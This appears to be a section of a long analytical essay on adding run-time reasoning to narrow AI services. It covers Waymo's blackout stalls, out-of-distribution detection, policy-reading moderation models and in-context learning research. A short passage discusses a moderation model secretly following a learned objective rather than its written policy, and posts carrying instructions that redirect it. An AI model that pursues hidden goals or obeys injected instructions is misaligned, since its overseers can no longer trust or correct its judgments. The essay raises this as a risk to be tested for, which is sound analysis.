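On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small.

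Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. At a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had coped fairly well at first, but that more of them requested checks as the blackout went on into the evening.

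Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of the cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 long stoppages, or about two per car. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, knew of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

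People trying to clear the streets also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo blamed these delays too on the surge in requests from its cars.

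Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He seems right about the staffing. Remote workers can cover a large fleet cheaply if cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

A shortage of staff may not have been the only cause of the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made them worse. Some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have needed to free particular cars first, and a queue that treats each car separately would not prioritize those cars.

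Smith also questioned whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for help is at level 4. Under J3016, a level 4 system should reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself when it can't continue, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over on request. Smith argued that level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. On this view, a service that abstains needs a default that stays safe even if nobody answers. Stopping is a good default for a payment, but a stationary car can block an ambulance.

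Waymo responded by depending less on the remote staff. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Allison Drutchas, a lawyer for the company, later described the change at a safety forum. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* quotes Drutchas as saying that in some areas and at some times, a car should "trust its opinion and proceed, even if it hasn't gotten a response".

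This moved a decision from a person into the deployed system, as premise 4 predicts. But the new behaviour requires little reasoning, because the cars already had the four-way-stop rule, and Waymo only gave them another input and removed a check. Whether removing the check was wise depends on how often the remote workers used to refuse requests. If they refused one in 10,000, the check mostly caused delay, but if they refused one in 50, the cars would have made many mistakes in a single evening without it.

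### Recognizing an unfamiliar case

The calculation so far is for a service that identifies hard cases perfectly. Suppose instead that its detector flags 80% of the hard cases and, by mistake, 5% of the easy ones. Out of 100,000 cases, it sends staff 1,600 hard ones and 4,900 easy ones. Staff then have more than three times as much work as with perfect identification, and three-quarters of it is unnecessary.

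The benefit depends on which hard cases the detector misses. The model would get 200 of the 2,000 hard cases wrong. If these errors are spread evenly, 40 of them are among the 400 cases the detector misses, and the error rate on everything the model still decides falls to 0.14%. But a model may be most confident where it is most mistaken. If all 200 errors are among the 400 missed cases, the error rate is 0.31%, slightly higher than with no handover, and the staff would have spent their time on cases the model was going to get right.

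Could better training always produce a good detector? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* In their setting, a model trains only on familiar cases. It then meets a mixture in which a share α of cases is unfamiliar, and it has to label the familiar ones correctly and reject the others. Its overall error is

R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out,

where R_in is its error rate on familiar cases and R_out is the share of unfamiliar cases it fails to reject. Detection counts as learnable if, with enough training examples, the expected error gets as close as we like to the best that any model of the same type could achieve. This has to hold for every kind of unfamiliar case that the theory allows.

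Fang and colleagues prove that if the theory places no restrictions on the data, detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable, except for trivial types of model. The difficulty is that two situations with identical training data can require opposite rules. For example, a filter trained on honest invoices might be used at either of two companies, and the training data doesn't indicate which. At one, the only unfamiliar messages are holiday photographs, so the filter should accept everything that looks like an invoice. At the other, most incoming invoices are forgeries that look exactly like honest ones, so the filter would make the fewest errors by rejecting all invoices.

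This is a worst case, and the paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, it is learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and the type of model is flexible enough. With enough data, the training set will include every familiar input, and the model can reject all the rest. This is realistic for postcodes but not for camera images, which are also finite in number but far too numerous for a developer to collect.

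Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared many detectors for image classifiers and found that the detectors were much better at rejecting images quite unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures, than images from new categories that resembled the old ones. Many dangerous cases are of the second sort, such as a construction worker holding a stop sign, who looks a lot like a pedestrian leaning on one.

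Adversaries can make their inputs look ordinary, as in the estate-agent fraud, and they can also attack the handover to human reviewers. If odd-looking messages go to reviewers, a spammer can fill the queue with thousands of odd but harmless ones, and the operator must then either accept long delays or let the filter decide.

An operator can sometimes learn of an unfamiliar case from an outside source instead of detecting it from the input. A power company knows about a blackout before most cars reach a dark junction, and a city knows when it will close a road. These signals avoid the problem that Fang and colleagues studied, but they can arrive too late, as the flood alert did in Atlanta. For cases that no outside source can report, an operator might use a reasoning model to decide which ones to hand over to a person. This would bring run-time reasoning back into the service, but only to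 choose between the usual system and a person.

### Pressure to widen the domain

Restrictions cost money because customers often want service in the excluded cases. After the May floods, Smith told Bloomberg, "Long term, you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather," because people still have to get around in the rain. Smith thought a pause was the responsible choice in the short term and expected Waymo to need more training, simulation and data to solve the problem.

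Growth also gives a company a strong incentive to reduce how often its cars send requests for help. If each car keeps needing help equally often, the remote staff has to grow as fast as the fleet. By May 2026, Waymo was offering paid rides in 11 American cities and testing in more than a dozen others. Waymo said it changed its confirmation checks partly to match them to its current scale.

Still, some restrictions have lasted for decades. Vancouver's SkyTrain has run without drivers since the mid-1980s on tracks separated from road traffic, so its trains don't need to interpret a police officer's hand signals or decide whose turn it is at a junction. Passport scanners have kept a narrow input format because the governments that want passports to be readable also issue them. In both cases, the organization that benefits from the restriction also controls the inputs, and people have other ways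 to do what the service excludes. A robotaxi company has much less control over its inputs because its customers want to use streets that other people drive on, dig up and close.

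## Content moderation by models that read a written policy

Social media platforms have long moderated posts with a mix of fixed classifiers, retraining and human review of doubtful cases. Since 2025, some have begun to use policy-reading models, language models that receive a written policy with each post and judge the post against it. This is the clearest example so far of operators deliberately adding run-time reasoning to a narrow service.

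### Classifiers trained on labelled posts

In the older method, developers train a classifier for each kind of violation. Reviewers label thousands of posts as, say, harassment or not harassment, and the classifier learns to predict their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy the reviewers applied. It can only infer the policy from what the posts labelled as violations have in common. The resulting heuristic is fast, cheap to run and often accurate.

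These classifiers go out of date when the policy changes, even if people keep posting the same things. In March 2026, for example, Meta changed its rules on QAnon and Antifa. Under the new rule, set out in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta removes content about these movements when it also contains signs of a threat. Retraining on posts labelled under the old rule would teach a classifier the old rule, so reviewers have to relabel the posts first. Monitoring the posts for drift would not reveal the problem, because only the correct labels have changed.

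Policies are also long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy and 3,014 in that of Bluesky, a much smaller network. A label records the outcome of applying the whole policy to a post, but not which parts of the policy determined that outcome.

Users change their wording to get past the classifiers. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes "algospeak" as language that people adapt in response to moderation, with changes ranging from swapping single words to rearranging whole messages. A broad audience still has to understand it, which limits how far it can depart from ordinary language. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, cites an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its caption reads "6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji, because "juice" sounds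 like "Jews". A classifier trained before anyone used the emoji this way would not have learned to treat it as hateful.

### Putting the policy in the input

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading model that anyone can download in two sizes (120b and 20b). A developer first writes a policy in ordinary language. For example, a video-game forum's policy might ban posts that explain how to cheat but allow complaints about cheaters. The forum's software sends the model the policy and one post. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and gives a label, and the developer decides what to do with the post. If an unclear policy led to a wrong label, the developer can read the reasoning, edit the policy and try again without retraining the model.

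Suppose players start calling cheats "vitamins". With the older method, the forum would have to collect and label enough posts that use the word to retrain its classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderator can add a sentence explaining the word to the policy, and the change applies to the next post. Someone still has to notice the new word, unless the model infers its meaning from the rest of the post.

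OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy.

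| Model | Items exactly right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before policy training | 32.5% |

These scores look low because the test is strict. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%. The extra training raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points, enough to overtake GPT-5. gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one public test set and slightly lower on another.

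OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so they remain the better choice for a stable kind of violation with plenty of data. It also says that the model can need a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on everything people post.

### Cheap models first

To reduce computation, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content relevant to subjects such as biology and self-harm, and runs Safety Reasoner only on that content. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. Even so, OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

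If the small classifier costs c per item, the reasoning model costs C, and the classifier passes on a share f of items, the average cost is

c + f × C.

If C = 1,000c and f = 2%, that is 21c per item, about a fiftieth of the cost of sending every item to the reasoning model.

The savings matter at the scale of a social network. Majumdar and colleagues spent up to $49 to have Google's Gemini 3.5 judge 4,000 posts, or up to about 1.2 cents a post. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, roughly 3.7 million a day, and judging them all at that price would cost about $46,000 a day. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Judging 200 billion of them at the same price would cost about $2.5 billion, though Meta can presumably run its own models for less.

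However, the first stage of a cascade is still a learned heuristic. If the classifier flags 95% of violations and the reasoning model recognizes 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. If an opponent disguises a violation so that the classifier misses it, it never reaches the reasoning model. OpenAI therefore sets its classifiers to flag anything that might be relevant. This probably works best when the classifier checks for something broad, such as whether a text is about biology at all, because it is harder to hide a text's subject than its purpose while keeping it useful to readers.

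### Independent tests

Majumdar's team tested whether models given Bluesky's written policy would moderate posts better than Bluesky's existing system, which uses software from the company Hive for six labels and human moderators for three. Team members labelled the posts themselves to provide the reference answers. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, they judged 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky had labelled only 12% of the unsafe posts, with no false alarms. Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Gemini's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky.

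Whether Gemini is therefore the better moderator depends on how much harm false alarms do. By these figures, it wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 harmless posts, or 1.5%. Meta reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content on its platforms. A platform that automatically removed whatever Gemini flagged would therefore delete far more legitimate speech. The sample contains only about 27 unsafe posts, so all these rates are rough.

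Adding detailed rules to the policy's short definitions roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. But Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta had trained on a fixed list of harms, adapted poorly to a different policy. It scored 0.14 with Meta's list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

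Policies become much harder to apply when their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29. In one case, a chatbot advising on the use of someone's social media posts normally had to explain that it wasn't giving legal advice. If the user was under deadline pressure, it instead had to tell them to stop until lawyers had approved the work. The third policy had a similar structure but used invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data.

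The larger gpt-oss-safeguard identified the exact set of broken rules in 38.6% of conversations with the first policy, 2.0% with the second and 0.2% with the third. GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time, and supplied the other rules that affected it, its scores rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. Much of its difficulty with the second policy was therefore in combining the rules. A developer can reduce this difficulty by organizing the policy this way, but must then run the model about 29 times per conversation.

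More reasoning helped most when the policy was least familiar. On a more lenient score, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference for policies with independent rules, but added 5.5 points for those with interacting rules and 14.5 for those with invented concepts. This supports the idea behind premise 4 that run-time reasoning is most useful in unfamiliar cases, although here the policies were unfamiliar, not the posts.

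Consistency is another problem. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording can change decisions about identical posts. In the Bluesky study, 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when it received more or less of the policy. Different models also interpreted the same policy differently. For a crude insult to Christ, one model cited the rule on religious intolerance and another cited the rule on rudeness. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such cases, they often disagreed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in slurs reclaimed by the targeted group, which a policy may not distinguish from abuse.

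There is much less evidence about languages and evasion. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general-knowledge questions instead of moderation decisions. At high reasoning effort, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, which suggests its moderation would also vary by language. The Bluesky and SafePyramid tests used fixed collections of material, so no opponent could look for wording the models would miss.

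### Meta's move away from human reviewers

Meta is making the largest known change of this kind. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside companies that supply human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. Meta said that in early tests the tools stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police.

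The heise article *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta expected them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The models had learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta had been using Google's Gemini but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It did not explain in its March announcement whether its models receive the written rules with each post, so they may combine the older and newer methods.

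Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. But according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), employees told The Guardian in November that the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down legitimate posts. They also said users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report of one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

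Both accounts could be true. Suppose 80% of decisions concern English posts, and mistakes are initially equally common in all languages. If mistakes then fall by 30% on English posts and rise by 55% on the rest, the total still falls by 13%. Meta could settle the question by publishing its results for each language.

*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also cites the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the counts depend on which takedowns the group hears about, and the 2026 figure includes months before the March announcement.

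Meta's statistics may become harder to interpret, because the company is also starting to use AI to estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the moderating model, the estimate won't include them. Human measurement can also be unreliable. Instagram's estimated rate of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025, apparently because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers.

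The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to the new system. Its co-chairs welcomed the plan in March but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results. In July, the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that leading models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. The models refused requests to criticize these governments more than twice as often as requests to criticize more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). That study tested what models would write, and a model that won't criticize a government might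 still moderate other people's criticism fairly. The Board was still inviting public comments for its direct study of moderation when it published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) in October.

### Why platforms are switching

According to premise 4, operators will adopt run-time reasoning because unpredictable inputs defeat their heuristics. Meta cites adversaries as one reason for using AI, which it describes as well suited to areas such as drug sales and scams, where opponents "are constantly changing their tactics". MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports that in October the company introduced a language model to detect advertisements that look harmless but lead people to illegal material. But Meta's other example of suitable work is repetitive review of graphic content, where the main benefit is that people do not have to look at it.

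The ability to change policies quickly matters more for OpenAI than for Meta, which said that its rules were not changing as part of its switch. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks, and Safety Reasoner lets it do this faster than retraining would. Quick policy changes don't always require reasoning. The system in *Case as Judge* compares each new post with stored examples and counts the current label of every sufficiently similar example as a vote. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the examples, without changing the deployed models.

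Cost may be the strongest motive. The Financial Times' sources said that Meta expected to save billions of dollars and wanted the money for its investments in AI, which Meta denies. The models' cost should be compared with that of human reviewers, because Meta is mostly replacing them rather than its cheap classifiers. If a reviewer earns $6 an hour and spends 30 seconds on a post, the review costs 5 cents, about four times what Gemini cost in the Bluesky study. A company could save money by replacing reviewers with models even if its inputs never changed.

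Job cuts then make the change harder to reverse. In May 2026, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. TikTok announced 300 job cuts in July, which RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) presents as part of a wider trend of replacing moderators with AI. A platform with fewer reviewers can take over fewer of the cases that are difficult for its models.

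Moderation therefore only partly supports premise 4. Operators are adding reasoning to the deployed system, but the earlier system already included reasoning by the people who handled cases that classifiers could not. Much of the change is a shift of that work from people to models.

### A written objective

The most serious hazard in premise 5 is a model that pursues an objective nobody wrote down. Policy-reading models look much safer in this respect. People write the policy, can inspect it and can change it without retraining anything. The model has a bounded task, one post and one label, and its weights don't change between posts. It reasons at run time, but it need not be a learned optimizer. (Whether its written reasoning really produces the label, and whether a post can contain instructions that redirect it, are separate problems.)

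But the written policy does not completely determine the labels. Safety Reasoner was rewarded for agreeing with experts. A model could do that by applying the policy it receives, or by learning what those experts usually object to and paying less attention to the text. As with the door and the red object, training rewards both methods equally as long as they give the same answers. They give different answers when a platform writes an unusual policy.

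Llama Guard shows that this can happen, since it did worse than its parent model even when given Bluesky's rules. The near-total failure of gpt-oss-safeguard on SafePyramid's invented concepts might have the same cause, but those policies were also longer and harder to understand. A cleaner test would reverse one familiar rule in a short policy, for example by allowing insults and banning compliments. If a model kept flagging the insults, its developers would know that it was still following a rule from its training.

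## In-context learning: adaptation inside the deployed model

A policy-reading model adopts a new rule when a person edits its policy. Premise 4 also covers a model that learns from recent cases while it runs, without such edits and with its weights frozen. Researchers can train networks to do this, and since 2022 they have worked out in some detail which kinds of training data produce the ability. Most of their experiments use small artificial tasks, so applying the results to a spam filter or a fraud check requires care.

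### A bandit whose better arm changes

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Suppose one arm pays £1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%. A player gets 100 pulls per episode, and before each episode a coin toss decides which arm is better. A player who always pulls the same arm or chooses at random earns £50 per episode on average. A player who pulls the left arm three times, then stays with it if it paid at least twice and switches otherwise, earns almost £87 on average.

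If developers train a network on thousands of these episodes, training will favour weights that make the network explore first and then exploit what it finds, because no fixed choice scores well across episodes. Researchers call this meta-learning, in which training across many tasks produces a network that can itself learn a new one. The network's weights store a method for finding the better arm, but the result for the current episode is held only in short-term memory, which the training program clears before the next episode.

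The three-pull player earns more than a fixed choice only if the better arm changes often enough between episodes. If the left arm is better in a share q of episodes, always pulling it earns 10 + 80q pounds, while the three-pull player earns about 85.4 + 2.4q. Once q exceeds about 97%, the fixed choice earns more. Lange and Sprekeler's networks likewise settled on a fixed choice when their rewards varied too little.

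### Networks trained to learn

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) both trained such networks. They used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, the network received its previous action and the reward that followed. The name RL² refers to a slow layer of reinforcement learning that sets the weights and a fast one that the trained network carries out by itself.

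Duan and colleagues' network earned an average of 83.5 on bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls, compared with 49.9 for random play and 82.8 for a close approximation to the Gittins index, a strategy that is provably optimal for a very similar problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the approximation. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that strategy, so the shortfall came from the slow training method and not from a limit on what the network could represent.

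Wang and colleagues froze their network's weights after 20,000 episodes and tested it on new two-armed bandits. The networks from the best training runs beat two standard bandit algorithms. A network that did not receive the rewards as input did no better than chance.

In another of their experiments, the payout rates changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The input didn't indicate which kind of episode it was, but the network gave more weight to recent results when the rates were changing quickly. Later work supports the conclusion that training on shifting data can produce a model that tracks shifts. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several types of network on data with hidden switching points, and the networks' predictions came close to the best possible. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang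 and Zhu (2026) show mathematically how a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can learn to discount old examples when the right answer drifts.

But the learned method is fitted to the shifts in training. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on machines where one arm's odds determined the other's, the networks did worse on machines with independent arms.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea on a far larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world. Each task has a goal and some rules, often hidden, about what happens when certain objects come together. AdA gets several attempts at a task and keeps its memory between them. The team trained it on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, then froze its weights and gave it 1,000 new tasks. Its score rose with further attempts on more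 than 80% of them. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as fast as human players, though the humans complained of lag.

The variety of training tasks mattered here too. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks did worse than agents trained on a pool of 25 billion, and the gap was wider for the larger of two models. AdA failed one task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. This rarely came up in training.

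### From recalling tasks to solving new ones

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the training to reward networks that learn. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked what happens when training instead rewards recall of tasks from a very long list.

Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A transformer receives up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers x and a result y = w·x + noise, and predicts the next result. The training data contain M different tasks, and the model trains on each one many times with fresh examples. There are two good ways to predict the result.

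- Recall compares the examples with the M lists from training and averages those lists, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is its total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- Ridge regression ignores the M lists and calculates w from the examples alone: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the examples' inputs and y their results.

Recall is the best possible method on the training tasks, and ridge regression is the best possible on new ones. A version with one number instead of eight shows how much their predictions can differ. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 2, and a new task has slope 5. The examples are x = 1, y = 5 and x = 2, y = 10, with σ² = 0.25. For x = 3 the right answer is 15. Recall uses the nearest training slope, 2, and predicts 6. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 25/5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts about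 14.3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like recall and did badly on new tasks. It moved toward ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks brought the model closer to recall, while above it, further training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though recall would have scored better on the training tasks. At 32,768 tasks, each task appeared about 3,900 times in the standard training run.

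The threshold depends on the set-up. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorize. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold, and doubling the length of w roughly doubled it. The direction of the effect might generalize, and it agrees with Hubinger's toy model, in which working out the answer at run time beats storing it once there are enough different tasks.

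### When the weights can also hold the answer

Many of a real service's inputs keep the same label for years, so a model could memorize those labels and ignore recent evidence. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to look at eight images of handwritten characters, each with a numerical label, and then label a ninth image. Each character keeps one label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth image also appears in three of the first eight, so the model can either remember its label or copy it from the context.

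The researchers tested whether the trained model relied on context or memory. They gave it new characters with arbitrary labels, which it could label correctly only by using the context, and familiar characters missing from the context, which it could label correctly only from memory.

| Change in the training data | Learning from context | Recall from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Rises | Falls |
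| More kinds of character (100 to 1,600) | Rises | Falls |
| More variation within each kind | Rises | Falls |
| More skew toward common kinds | Falls | Mostly rises, for the commonest kinds |

The last row qualifies the idea that long-tailed data encourage run-time learning. Many rare kinds encourage it, especially if they arrive in clusters, but skew discourages it. When the frequency of the kth most common character was proportional to 1/k, roughly as for words in English, one model kept both abilities, storing common characters in its weights and able to use the context for the rest. Spam seems to suit in-context learning, since a campaign may send thousands of similar messages in a few days and then stop. However, *Contrast Matters* (2026), which extends this work to real language tasks, finds that the examples in a context also need to contrast with one another, or the model may learn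 to copy labels indiscriminately.

In-context learning can also disappear with further training. Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences, so that the context always held the answer. In-context learning rose, peaked and then faded as the model came to rely on memorized labels. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer monitoring only the loss would not have noticed the change. Deeper models did not prevent the fading. More kinds of character and moderate skew slowed it, while extreme skew stopped in-context learning from appearing at all. A penalty on large weights may have prevented the fading entirely.

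*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same rise and decline in this task. It also tests a version that reassigns the labels in every sequence, so models must learn them from context rather than memorize them. The models compared differ mainly in how soon and how reliably they learn to do this.

This may also be why Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks never learned from context while Wang's did. Chan's networks could memorize answers in the character task, but Wang's bandit tasks had no answers to memorize.

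### Simplicity against fit

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold and the fading with one trade-off. Recall fits the training data better, but it is more complicated, because the model has to store every task. They treat training as a gradual change in the odds between the two strategies:

log(odds of recall over the general method) = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C.

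N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better recall fits the training data, and C is how much more complex recall is. They estimate each strategy's complexity as the compressed size of a program for it, together with the data the program needs. They set γ, α and a third constant inside C by fitting the formula to trained models.

Early in training N is small, C dominates, and the model prefers the general method. As N grows, the first term catches up, and recall takes over when the two are equal:

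N* = (C / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks increases C, because there is more to store, and reduces ΔL, because a long enough list of tasks covers most of what could come up. If α were 0.5, doubling C would quadruple the training needed before recall replaced the general method. With enough tasks, that could take longer than any realistic training run.

The formula closely matched the predictions of real transformers on three kinds of toy problem, including regression. It also implies that Raventós's threshold is less absolute than it looked. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models drifted slowly toward recall even with very many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, models moved only toward ridge regression, in runs of up to two million steps. The drift appeared in a different task, guessing the mix of balls in an urn, so the disagreement is unresolved.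 In both studies, extra capacity could make a model memorize more, which counts against the expectation that scale alone favours run-time learning.

Two other explanations concern how the strategies interact during training. According to *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), models in a task like Singh's end up with a hybrid of memory and context, and in-context learning appears along the way partly because it and the hybrid help each other develop. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that once the model has memorized an association, the training signal for in-context learning shrinks on the data that memory handles, so only the rare data sustain it.

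### Frozen models on changing data

The experiments closest to a deployed service use tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained once on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given some labelled rows, such as past payments marked fraudulent or honest, the model predicts the label of a new row. An operator can keep the model current by replacing the labelled rows, without changing its weights.

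*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with conventional systems that update their parameters as data arrive, using five real and four synthetic data streams, all with changing patterns.

| System | How it adapts | Mean accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | Recent rows as input | 86.9% | 167 ms |
| TabICL | Recent rows as input | 86.0% | 58 ms |
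| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Recent rows as input | 83.8% | 599 ms |
| EvoAutoML | Updates itself | 81.0% | 37 ms |
| TabPFN | Recent rows as input | 80.5% | 103 ms |
| Streaming Random Patches | Updates itself | 80.3% | 8 ms |

TabFM came first on eight of the nine streams. The frozen models also recovered faster after a sudden change, because they could pick up the new pattern from a few new rows.

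The two TabPFN rows are the most relevant to premise 4. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained their version on simulated data whose underlying causes change over time. It has the same size and design as the original TabPFN, so its 3.3-point lead comes from its training data. Most of that lead came from three of the nine streams, and the scores differed little on the other six.

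The frozen models have drawbacks for a busy service. They were mostly slower than their rivals, even though they ran on graphics processors and their rivals ran on ordinary ones. TabFM would be too slow to assess a payment within 100 milliseconds, as Stripe's Radar does. The frozen models also depend on fresh labels. When Verma and colleagues refreshed TabICL's rows only once every 1,000 cases, its accuracy on smart-meter data fell from 90.6% to 71.0%, although it fell by less than two points on two other streams. Every system got worse when labels arrived late, and the frozen models declined about as much as the best of the others.

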